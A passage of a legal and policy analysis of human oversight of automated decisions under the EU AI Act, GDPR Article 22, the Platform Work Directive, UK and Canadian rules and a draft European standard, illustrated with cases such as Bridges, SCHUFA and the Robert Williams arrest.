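Ben can repeat many of Anna's mistakes without seeing her answers. Suppose 40 of the 100 false matches are close lookalikes, which each reviewer misses 60% of the time, and the other 60 are easy cases, which each misses 10% of the time. Each reviewer still misses 30. Both miss about 14 of the lookalikes and perhaps one of the easy cases, so about 15 false matches get through instead of nine. Face recognition is prone to this because it selects people who resemble someone on the list.

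The stadium could estimate *k* by adding known false matches to the queue. If Anna confirms 30 of them and Ben judges independently, he should reject about 21, or about 15 if lookalikes are common. If he rejects only one or two, he is probably copying her decisions. Article 14(5) does not expressly require such a test.

Adding a second reviewer also means missing more correct matches. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of correct matches, requiring both to confirm misses 19% of them. Those misses are less serious for a stadium than for police looking for a missing child, which may be part of the reason for the exception.

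#### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop, a crime he had not committed. A face recognition search on a still from the shop's security video had returned his old driving licence photo. The police then showed a line-up that included a photo of him to a security contractor, who had seen the thief only in the video. The contractor picked Williams, who spent about 30 hours in custody.

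The line-up was weak confirmation of the software's match. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so anyone who compared the line-up with the same video was likely to choose him too. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a face recognition result alone, or on a line-up that directly follows one.

A rule like Article 14(5) might not have prevented the arrest. The contractor probably lacked the training the rule requires, but two trained analysts working from the same poor image could have made the same mistake.

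#### Clause 5.8 of the draft standard

Clause 5.8 of the draft European standard on human oversight deals with these systems. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of the draft, shows five headings under the clause, covering technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs, the review process and interface, mechanisms for reviewers' independence, documentation, and reviewers' competence.

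Technical prevention corresponds to the lock at the stadium gate, which a provider can build and an assessor can test. Independence mechanisms, such as hiding Anna's answer from Ben, would address *k*. They would help less with lookalikes that fool both reviewers. Competence matters more there, because reviewers who are good at comparing faces have a lower *m*.

### The "human failsafe" in *Bridges*

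The English Court of Appeal considered a similar two-person check in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2020). South Wales Police had used live face recognition in public places, and a man who objected to two deployments in Cardiff challenged its use. An officer could stop someone only after two people, at least one of them a police officer, had decided to act on the match.

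One claim concerned the public sector equality duty, under which British public authorities must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The claimant argued that the police had never found out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The lower court had rejected the claim, partly because it saw the human check as "an important failsafe".

The Court of Appeal disagreed. The equality duty concerns the process an authority follows, not the substance of its decisions, so a check on individual matches was irrelevant to it. The judges added that people also make mistakes, especially in identification, which is why juries in English criminal trials hear warnings about mistaken identification. The check also did not address the complaint that the police had not obtained information about possible bias.

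The judgment's figures show how much the police relied on the human check. Of 290 alerts in deployments between mid-2017 and June 2018, 208 (72%) were false. The share was 66% for men and 82% for women. Some of the false alerts for women were due to the lookalike problem, as they came from two people whose features were so generic that the software matched them unusually often.

A police officer who had studied the alerts saw no sign of bias. The court did not accept this as an answer, because nobody knew the race or sex of all the people the cameras had scanned without raising an alert. Reviewers who confirm matches lack the same information, since they see only the faces that the software flags.

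The reasoning in *Bridges* fits Article 14(5) well, because that paragraph applies "in addition" to the provider's other oversight measures. If nobody can properly understand a system, its provider does not comply with the rest of Article 14 just because two people confirm each match. However, *Bridges* does not bind courts that interpret the AI Act, and the judges did not find that the software was biased or that the human check was useless.

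The judges also defended duties that guarantee a process without guaranteeing an outcome. They reasoned that good processes make better decisions more likely and help make authorities accountable whatever the outcome. One could argue much the same for a rule that prescribes a human act, as long as the act involves more than clicking a button.

### Closing a platform worker's account

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 applies to companies that organise work through apps, such as food delivery and ride-hailing firms. Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account, or any other decision equally detrimental to the worker, "shall be taken by a human being".

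Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas that suggests why this matters. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing.

The directive combines this prescribed act with two other kinds of requirement. Article 10(2) concerns capacity and requires platforms to provide enough staff for effective oversight, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. It also protects these staff from dismissal or discipline for doing this work, a protection that Article 14 of the AI Act does not mention. Article 11 comes closer to guaranteeing an outcome, because a platform whose decision infringes a worker's rights must rectify the decision or, where that is impossible, offer adequate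 compensation.

Suppose a delivery platform closes a courier's account on 1 March. It must give her written reasons by the day the closure takes effect and name a contact person who can discuss the facts with her. If she asks for a review on 10 March, the platform has until 24 March to reply. But if the closure infringed her rights, Article 11(3) requires the platform to rectify it within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision", which read literally means by 15 March. A platform that waits until the review deadline to reply could therefore miss the deadline for rectifying the closure.

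Companies cannot easily avoid the directive by calling their software advisory, because its text on EUR-Lex defines automated decision-making systems as those that "take or support" decisions with significant effects on workers. The rules on human oversight and review also protect self-employed couriers, although Article 11 excludes people who count as business users under a separate EU regulation.

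Data protection authorities enforce these articles on data protection matters, and can impose fines up to the higher of the two limits in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They already have some experience with platforms. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August for automated decisions about its drivers. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber will appeal.

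#### Which countries have adopted it

A directive binds member states, which have to turn it into national law. Until they do, a courier generally cannot rely on it in a claim against a private company. Only four countries met the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into law.

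The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three countries, not including Lithuania, and eight that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark. The European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can also take them to the Court of Justice, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a whistleblower directive. For now, couriers in most of the EU depend on data protection law and existing national law.

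### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government has a similar rule for its own decisions, but applies it only where the stakes are high. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make administrative decisions or related assessments about clients. Before using one, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with weighted questions about matters such as the system's design, its data and the type of decision. The score places the project at a level from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high impact), according to a Government of Canada guide to peer review (2025). At the higher levels, a human must make the final decision.

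Departments have an incentive to score low on the assessment, since a low score lets them automate more. Peer review, which starts at level 2, and publication of the assessment are safeguards against this. *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (Government of Canada, 2024) revises the wording so that a senior official must approve the assessment as well as complete and publish it.

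The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision with a system's help. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems take much the same approach.

### Are prescribed acts just formalities?

Suppose the delivery platform's software recommends closing 200 accounts, and a manager selects them all and clicks "confirm". The manager has arguably made 200 decisions, but nobody has thought about any of them. Critics of human oversight expect such cases to be common. Green worried that oversight rules legitimise flawed algorithms, and the manager's click does make the closures look more considered than they were.

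The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, and contrasts it with a "merely procedural formality" (EDPS, 2025). This definition is close to the outcome reading. Complying with a rule that only requires an act would not be enough to meet it, because a person can perform the act without improving the decisions.

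The best reply is that acts are easier to verify than capacities. If the stadium's log shows only one confirmation before stewards turned a fan away, the breach is clear. The Act requires these systems to log who verified each match, so an inspector could check this with the kind of checklist that Langer and colleagues describe. The inspector might need a trial with representative users to show that overseers lacked the capacity to oversee a system, and would then have to defend the pass mark. Platform workers have a further advantage because the directive lets courts order a platform to disclose relevant evidence it controls.

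But this advantage mostly helps against platforms that involve no human at all. Once a manager is clicking "confirm", the dispute is about whether she really took the decision. A court would then want to know how long she had, what she could see and whether she was free to refuse, which is much the same evidence it would need to assess her capacity for oversight. If the court interprets "taken" or "separately" as requiring more, the rule becomes more valuable, but a breach becomes harder to prove.

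The criticism is therefore strongest against a prescribed act with no supporting duties. It applies less to the Platform Work Directive, mainly because the directive requires written reasons. The manager who closes 200 accounts must give 200 workers a statement of reasons by the day each closure takes effect. A language model could draft these statements in minutes, so they alone would not prove that anyone had considered the cases. The contact person's role is harder to automate, because the directive requires someone competent to discuss the facts with the worker. If that person cannot explain why the courier lost her account, the courier has some evidence that no human decided to close it.

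## Data protection law: judging whether a human really decided

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. Whether it applies often depends on what the person in the process actually did. For example, a courier who suspects that software closed her account needs evidence that no human made the decision.

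### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The examples in recital 71 are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. The rule covers any automated processing of personal data, so it can apply to a simple formula as well as an AI system. It binds the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to process the data.

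The text describes a right, but the judges in the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as *SCHUFA*, read it as a prohibition in principle. A controller can therefore infringe it even if the person affected never objects. There are three exceptions, for decisions that:

- are necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
- have a basis in EU or national law that also lays down suitable safeguards
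- rest on the person's explicit consent.

A controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. According to the judgment, a national law that authorises automated decisions must provide the same rights. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

Human involvement therefore matters at two stages. If a person takes a real part in the decision, the prohibition does not apply. If nobody does and the controller relies on an exception, the person affected can ask for a human to review the decision afterwards. The controller has to provide the reviewer but does not have to change the decision, so a borrower may be refused again even after a careful review.

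A borrower can demand human intervention under Article 22 if a computer alone refuses the loan, but not if a loan officer refuses it after ten seconds with the file, provided those ten seconds count as human involvement. If any involvement were enough, a bank could avoid the article with little effort.

### When does a person's involvement count?

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token human review. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which the authorities now cooperate, later endorsed the guidelines. They require meaningful oversight by a person who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result does not take the decision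 outside Article 22. When the controller assesses the data protection impact of its system, it should also record how far humans are involved and at what stage.

Article 26 of the AI Act also requires overseers to have authority and competence. Under the guidelines, however, their conduct matters too. An officer may have the power to depart from a score and still have no influence on the result, because she never uses that power or never looks at anything except the score.

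The Amsterdam Court of Appeal judged such involvement in April 2023, in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its systems detected signs of fraud. It argued that humans had made these decisions, since specialists in its risk team investigated the signals and two of them had to agree before it deactivated an account. The lower court accepted this argument in 2021, but the Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the human intervention was much more than a purely symbolic act.

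On paper, Uber's procedure resembles the two-person check for biometric matches in Article 14(5) of the AI Act. But the outcome of the appeal did not depend on how many people had signed off. Uber knew what its specialists had looked at and why they had agreed with the software, so it was reasonable to expect the company to show this, especially since a driver could hardly prove that two employees in another country had not thought about the case.

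In the *Ola* case, the same court required the company to explain how it used the scores it calculated for drivers, including one for the probability of fraud, in automated decisions such as allocating rides. These scores came one step before the final decision about a driver, an issue the Court of Justice addressed eight months later in a dispute about credit.

### The credit score in *SCHUFA*

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies banks and other clients with information on people's creditworthiness. It calculates the probability that a person will, for example, repay a loan by comparing them with others who share certain characteristics. This probability is the person's score. A woman whom the judgment calls OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her.

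OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. The company told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act on her complaint, and she went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden.

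The Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was already an automated decision under Article 22, if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. As Verfassungsblog (2023) noted, this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

The Court of Justice divided Article 22(1) into three conditions, and found that SCHUFA's scoring met each of them.

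1. *There must be a decision.* The GDPR does not define the word. Recital 71 mentions that a decision "may include a measure", and the Court considered the concept broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
2. *It must rest solely on automated processing.* SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and nobody disputed this.
3. *It must have legal or similarly significant effects.* The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The score therefore affected OQ significantly, whoever signed the refusal.

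In the second step, the Court treated the score itself as the decision, and no human had taken part in calculating it. The Court therefore did not have to consider whether the bank employee's involvement was only a token gesture. The bank's behaviour mattered only for the third condition, as evidence of how the score affected people.

The Court took this approach mainly to avoid a gap in protection. If the bank alone took a "decision", SCHUFA would not have to give OQ the information that the GDPR grants to people subject to automated decisions, including meaningful information about the logic involved. The bank could not give it to her either, because it generally does not have it. With three parties involved in the process, Article 22 would then be easy to circumvent.

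According to the Court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), credit scoring is prohibited in principle only when clients give it a determining role in granting credit. The Court left it to the Wiesbaden court to assess whether German law contained a valid exception. That court had serious doubts, because the German provision regulated the *use* of scores and not their calculation.

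#### How far does the reasoning go?

The Court did not say how strongly a lender must draw on a score for the score to play a determining role. Refusing low scorers in almost all cases is enough. A bank that refuses 70% of them and approves the rest after looking at their accounts can reasonably argue that the score does not play that role.

It is also uncertain whether the reasoning covers an organisation that runs its own scoring software. The Court referred expressly to circumstances involving three parties. A bank that calculates the score itself has the information the borrower wants, or can get it from its supplier more easily than she can, which closes that part of the gap. The risk of circumvention remains, because the bank could still split one process into an automated score and a formal human signature. The broad definition of "decision" also does not depend on the number of parties.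 The reasoning therefore probably extends to in-house scores that settle the result, but a bank could fairly argue that the 2018 test of meaningful involvement should apply instead.

A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous evidence. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below a bank's threshold in a year and its officers refuse 990 of them. If officers would have refused 970 after seeing the same files without the score, the score made little difference to the totals. If they would have refused only 600, the score accounts for at least 390 refusals. "Draws strongly" refers to influence, so a bank should be able to defend itself with a sample of files that officers decided without seeing the score. Without such a sample, a court is likely to infer influence from the 990 refusals.

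### Why compliance with the AI Act does not settle the matter

The AI Act applies alongside the GDPR and leaves its scope unchanged. Banks and employers would find it convenient if oversight under the Act automatically counted as human involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) came fairly close to suggesting that it would in a 2021 joint opinion on the Commission's proposal for the Act. Laux and Ruschemeier report that the opinion said qualified human oversight could ensure respect for the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision.

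Laux and Ruschemeier agree that the AI Act and the GDPR are both meant to keep people from being subject to automated decisions without the possibility of human intervention. But they argue that a provider and a deployer can meet Articles 14(4)(b) and 26(2) of the AI Act and still produce an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the AI Act deals with choices that the provider and deployer make in advance about the system's design and who oversees it. In *SCHUFA*, the Court considered the whole process of granting a loan, including what happened after the company provided the score.

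They take the criterion from *SCHUFA* to be whether the final decision was decisively based on the earlier automated one, *even if* the person responsible had formal and substantive power to decide otherwise. The Court did not quite say this, because it did not examine the powers of anyone at the bank. But it follows fairly naturally from the Court's reasoning. If a low score is almost always followed by a refusal, the borrower is in the same position whether the officer lacked the power to approve the loan or had it and did not use it.

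On the capacity reading of Article 14, the main difference between the two laws is that a system complies with Article 14 if people can effectively oversee it, while a decision falls outside Article 22 only if a person actually took a meaningful part in it. Because of automation bias, a trained overseer with a working override may still defer to the score, so a system can comply with Article 14 while its decisions still fall under Article 22.

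The joint opinion is easier to reconcile with this argument than it first appears. Oversight that "could" secure the right will do so when overseers use their abilities. A bank whose officers have no training or authority will find it very hard to show that they took part meaningfully. Good oversight under the AI Act is therefore useful evidence under Article 22, but it is not a defence in itself. The opinion also predates *SCHUFA* by more than two years, so it could not reflect that ruling's point that a score might itself be the decision.

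On the outcome reading, the two laws would be closer but would still differ. An officer who reverses scores at random, or who approves applicants from her home town, influences the decisions without improving them. Article 22 contains no test of whether human involvement improves decisions, although under recital 71, controllers that use profiling should minimise the risk of errors by technical and organisational means.

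The test of influence could also lead a bank to overcorrect. In the earlier example, its officers would have to approve 90 more people with low scores to bring refusals down from 990 to 900. If the score was mostly right, many of those people would get loans they could not repay.

#### Who has to comply

The two laws also place most of their duties on different organisations, the AI Act on the provider and the GDPR on the controller. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the duty to counter automation bias does not make a provider a joint controller with the deployer unless a contract provides for this. Their reason is that a company that only supplies a system has no influence on what its customers do with particular people's data. On this view, a bank that buys scoring software is solely responsible under Article 22 for how it decides. If the bank instead buys finished scores from an agency,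 *SCHUFA* makes the agency responsible for its own automated decision as well.

Such an agency may have no duties under Article 14. Laux and Ruschemeier think SCHUFA's system is unlikely to meet the AI Act's definition of an AI system, so the leading judgment on automated decisions probably concerns software that the Act's oversight rules would not cover.

### One refused loan under both laws

Suppose Marta applies to a bank for a €15,000 loan after the high-risk rules have started to apply. The bank runs an AI system that it bought from a provider. The system scores her below the bank's threshold, and Jonas, a loan officer, refuses the application.

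In the first version, the provider ran trials in which loan officers who had twenty minutes for each file caught eight out of ten planted errors. The screen shows which facts lowered Marta's score, and Jonas can override it with one click. The bank has trained him, gives him the full twenty minutes and does not penalise overrides. On the capacity reading, the provider has met Article 14 and the bank has assigned a suitable overseer under Article 26.

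Jonas looks at the score, glances at the first page of the file and confirms the refusal. His colleagues work the same way, and together they have refused 990 of the last 1,000 applicants below the threshold. Marta can argue that his part in the decision was a token gesture, or that the score itself was the decision. If either argument succeeds, the bank needs one of the three exceptions. It must also let her obtain human intervention and contest the refusal. If it has told her that a human has already decided and the matter is closed, it has infringed the GDPR, even though its system complies with the AI Act.

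In the second version, the provider has designed the system badly. It shows a score with no explanation and does not let an officer record a different result. Jonas distrusts the system. He reads Marta's bank statements, phones her to ask about a gap in her income, and finds that her rent and an existing loan take up most of what she earns. He refuses the loan for that reason. If her finances had allowed it, he would have approved the loan by letter, as he has done for other applicants with low scores.

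A person clearly took this decision, so Article 22 does not restrict it. The provider has still breached Article 14 of the AI Act because it sold a system that people cannot properly interpret or override, and the system remains defective even if one conscientious officer works around it. The bank may also have breached the Act if it noticed the defects and kept using the system.

Marta receives the same refusal in both versions. A regulator could assess the provider's compliance from the product, its documentation and its trials, without examining Marta's case. But to apply Article 22, it has to find out what happened to her file. Laux and Ruschemeier think it is almost impossible to prove from outside that a human actually made a decision. Jonas's phone call would help in the second version, because it left a trace that software alone would not have produced. A regulator would find it harder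 to judge an officer who reads the file carefully, agrees with the score and writes nothing down.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would restate Article 22 as a set of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. The proposal is the half of the Digital Omnibus that deals mainly with data, and it has moved more slowly than the amendments to the AI Act. An early draft from the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change to Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed that in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

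The governments kept this position in the spring. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a compromise that preserves the prohibition, with limited exemptions, and its character as a right. But the compromise relaxes the contract exception. Under a recital in the June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a controller is not barred from automating a decision just because a human could also take it. If several automated solutions are equally effective, the controller should choose the least intrusive one.

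Marta's bank employs loan officers, so it finds it hard to argue that automated refusals are "necessary" for a contract when Jonas could do the job. Under the June wording, his availability would no longer count against the bank. The bank would then have less reason to put Jonas in front of the screen as a formality, and Marta would have a clear right to human intervention after an openly automated refusal. Critics can reply that she would lose the protection of having a person involved before the refusal, when it is easier to change someone's mind. The recital does not alter the meaning of "solely", so *SCHUFA* and the test of meaningful involvement would still matter for controllers that claim a human decided.

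The Council announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, negotiations between the institutions can begin once the European Parliament has settled its position. The current Article 22 applies until the institutions agree on a new version and it takes effect.

### The UK's "meaningful human involvement" test

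The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its national law when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

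The definition puts into statute roughly what the EU's authorities had put into guidelines. Its consequences have changed much more. British organisations may now generally automate significant decisions about people without relying on one of the three old exceptions. Decisions that use sensitive data are the main exception and remain tightly restricted. For other significant decisions, the organisation must have safeguards that inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

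If Marta lived in Leeds, her bank could therefore refuse her automatically, as long as it offered those safeguards. It would still matter whether Jonas's glance at the file was meaningful, because if it was, the bank would not owe her those safeguards under these articles. The reference to profiling suggests that a court should give weight to how much of the decision came from the score, which is close to the question in *SCHUFA*. But this is only one factor, and *SCHUFA* does not bind British courts because the Court of Justice decided it after the UK had left the EU.

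The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, set out what it expects of human reviewers in its guidance on AI and data protection, written for the earlier version of the law. Reviewers should actively check the system's recommendation, not apply it routinely. They need real influence on the decision, including the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. They should also weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider all available input data, and take other relevant factors into account. By this standard, Jonas's refusal in the first version looks automated, since he had the authority but weighed up nothing.

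Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. This could give banks and employers more certainty than a case-by-case test. It could also turn the test into a formality, for example if regulations treated a review as meaningful whenever a trained employee had opened the file. A regulation that didn't count reviews shorter than a realistic minimum time as meaningful would make token reviews easier to prove.

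## The draft European standard on human oversight

British ministers can decide by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, whereas the AI Act leaves such details to technical standards. The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft ("prEN" marks a proposed European standard). It is meant to turn the broad wording of Article 14 into requirements that an engineer can build to and an assessor can check. In practice, it could determine how much evidence a provider needs to show that people can oversee its system.

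### From one draft to three

The European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) listed human oversight among the areas for which the future Act would need standards. The Commission sent the final request to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. That date comes from the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter about a complaint discussed below.

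The two bodies work on AI through a joint committee. According to StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024), national experts received a working draft on 12 November 2024 and had four weeks to comment. At that stage, the committee planned to cover human oversight in the same document as logging and transparency.

Work on the AI standards then fell behind schedule. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that the bodies' technical boards adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. One measure was a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) shows that the single draft was nearly ready for public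 comment in early 2026. The experts had dealt with the last objections in January and sent their final version to the Commission.

The committee then split it up. In March, the Serbian standards institute registered a new Part 3 covering both transparency and human oversight. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, listed separate drafts on logging, transparency and human oversight. The logging part entered its public enquiry on 28 May.

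In a public enquiry, national standards bodies collect comments on a draft and vote on it. BSI, the British body, released the human oversight draft on 30 July 2026. DIN published it in Germany on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. As of early December, CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published the outcome.

A negative vote would not necessarily delay the standard for long. The draft on quality management failed its enquiry, which closed at the end of January 2026, because too few countries voted in favour and they represented too small a share of the population. The draft also drew 1,288 comments. The committee worked through them, and the finished standard was out by July. On 19 October it became the first harmonised standard for the AI Act to be cited in the EU's Official Journal, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports.

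That took less than nine months from the end of the enquiry. At the same pace, the Official Journal would cite the human oversight standard around the end of June 2027, five months before the rules for Annex III systems apply. The catalogue entry for the logging part, which is about two months ahead, gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027. The human oversight standard therefore looks set to miss the target of late 2026, and providers may have only a few months to adapt their products to the final text.

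Outsiders can't easily follow this process. According to ETUC's newsletter, all ongoing projects are confidential, and DIN sells the human oversight draft for €105.20 or more. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that the Commission was not ensuring a transparent, inclusive and accountable process. On 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for improvements (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

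### What the draft covers

DIN publishes the draft's table of contents for free. The headings show which subjects the draft covers, but not exactly what it requires. The draft contains both requirements and guidance, and the headings don't show which is which. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation.

With that caution, the table below matches the main clauses to the phrases of Article 14 they seem to specify. The last column gives the kind of evidence each clause appears to call for. A test produces a result, a function is something the provider builds into the system, and a document is something the provider writes. (The draft has its own table of correspondence with the Act, in Annex ZA.)

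| Clause of the draft | Phrase in Article 14 | Appears to call for |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.2 Reaction timeframe | "effectively overseen" while in use (paragraph 1) | Test, or at least an estimate |
| 5.2.3 Selection and documentation of measures | "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" (3) | Document |
| 5.2.4 Technical infeasibility of real-time intervention | "when technically feasible" (3)(a) | Document |
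| 5.2.5 Overload and conflict | "duly monitor its operation" (4)(a) | Unclear |
| 5.3.2 Retrospective review | "reverse the output" (4)(d) | Function |
| 5.3.3 Alert-triggered intervention | "detecting and addressing anomalies" (4)(a) | Function |
| 5.3.4 Continuous monitoring | "duly monitor its operation" (4)(a) | Function |
| 5.4 Measures for the deployer, with limits on residual risk | "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer" (3)(b) | Document |
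| 5.5 Awareness of automation bias, and testing for it | "remain aware" (4)(b) | Document and test |
| 5.6 Interpretation support and training material | "correctly interpret" (4)(c) | Function and document |
| 5.7.2 to 5.7.4 Disregard, override, reverse | The same three verbs (4)(d) | Function |
| 5.7.5 Safe state transition | "come to a halt in a safe state" (4)(e) | Function |

Clause 5.8 adds the rules for biometric matches, and clause 6 covers the instructions for use and the technical documentation.

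Most of the entries are functions and documents, which an assessor can check without watching anyone use the system. Only one heading mentions a test, though the text under others may include one. A separate draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), has one clause on testing and another on verifying risk control measures. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from a German technology association, treats human oversight as one of the risk controls the provider must implement and verify. A general test of whether oversight works may therefore come from the risk management standard rather than this one.

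#### Disregard, override and reverse

Article 14(4)(d) lists "disregard", "override" and "reverse" together, but the draft gives each verb its own clause, which suggests three separate functions. With the recruitment program, a recruiter *disregards* the ranking if she sets it aside and decides from the CV. She *overrides* it if she moves the applicant from the rejection list to the interview list and the program records her decision instead of its own. She *reverses* it if she withdraws a rejection that has already gone out and puts the applicant back in the process.

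The third function is the hardest to build, because it has to correct everything that followed from the output. A program that has notified the payroll system, the applicant and an outside agency of a rejection needs a way to correct all three notices. An assessor could check this fairly easily by rejecting a fictitious applicant, reversing the decision and looking for remaining traces of the rejection.

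Paragraph 4(d) also covers a decision not to use the system. No heading mentions that option, although the clause on disregarding outputs may include it. The option depends on the deployer having another way to do the work. If an employer has closed its old application portal, its recruiters can hardly stop using the system during the busiest week of the year.

### Twenty seconds to understand, five seconds to act

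The clause on the reaction timeframe directly follows the one on identifying risk scenarios, which suggests that the provider is meant to consider how quickly somebody has to react in each scenario. Because a reaction time can be measured, the clause could make the phrase "can be effectively overseen" much more concrete.

Suppose the software that guides a surgical robot mistakes an artery for other tissue. An alert appears on the surgeon's screen, and the instrument will reach the artery five seconds later. The surgeon can prevent the injury only if

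*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(act) + *t*(halt) < *t*(harm)

The surgeon notices the alert after one second. It contains a diagram and three lines of text, which take her 20 seconds to understand. Pressing the stop button takes another second, and the arm needs half a second to halt. The total is 22.5 seconds, but she has only five. The alert is therefore not a safeguard against this hazard, even though an auditor with a checklist could confirm that the system has an alert and a working stop button and that the surgeon has been trained.

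The provider has several ways to close the gap:

- It can make the robot move more slowly near blood vessels, so that the alert comes 30 seconds before contact.
- It can replace the diagram with a plain signal to stop, which the surgeon obeys first and investigates afterwards. If she understands it in one second, the total falls to 3.5 seconds.
- It can have the robot halt automatically and leave the surgeon to decide whether to continue.

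A surgeon who stops the robot whenever she sees the plain signal is no longer judging whether the software is right, and stopping at a bad moment can injure the patient. The signal therefore works only if the robot has a safe state to halt in, which clause 5.7.5 covers.

An average reaction time would also be misleading. Suppose the provider tests the plain signal on 20 surgeons, and the typical surgeon reacts in 3.5 seconds but five need more than five seconds. If the fault occurs in one operation in 1,000 and every reaction slower than five seconds leads to an injury, the signal reduces injuries to one in 4,000 operations. That is an improvement, but a provider that reported only the typical time would imply that the signal removed the risk. The standard would have to state what share of overseers must react in time, or require the provider to choose that share in advance and justify it.

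Effective oversight requires enough time to react, which is easy to provide when decisions are slow. If the recruitment program sends out rejections after 48 hours, a recruiter who needs five minutes per application has plenty of time to review any single one. But she may still approve a wrong ranking because of automation bias.

#### When nobody can react in time

Some systems act faster than any person could, such as software that balances an electricity grid and may disconnect a district within a fraction of a second. Clause 5.2.4 covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and a provider might hope to use it as an exemption.

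Article 14 gives little support for that, since its feasibility exception does not extend to the duty in paragraph 1, and a standard cannot remove a duty that the Act imposes. The clause makes more sense if it directs the provider to other measures. For the grid, engineers could limit in advance how many homes the software may disconnect, and review each disconnection afterwards. If no combination of such measures amounts to effective oversight, the product does not comply.

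#### Overload

An overseer who reacts quickly to one alert may be far too slow when there are many. Suppose a nurse checks alerts from an AI system that monitors patients on several wards, and each alert takes 20 seconds to assess. The nurse can handle three alerts a minute by working without pause. If four arrive every minute, the queue grows by one alert a minute. After ten minutes, a new alert has ten ahead of it and waits 200 seconds before the nurse looks at it.

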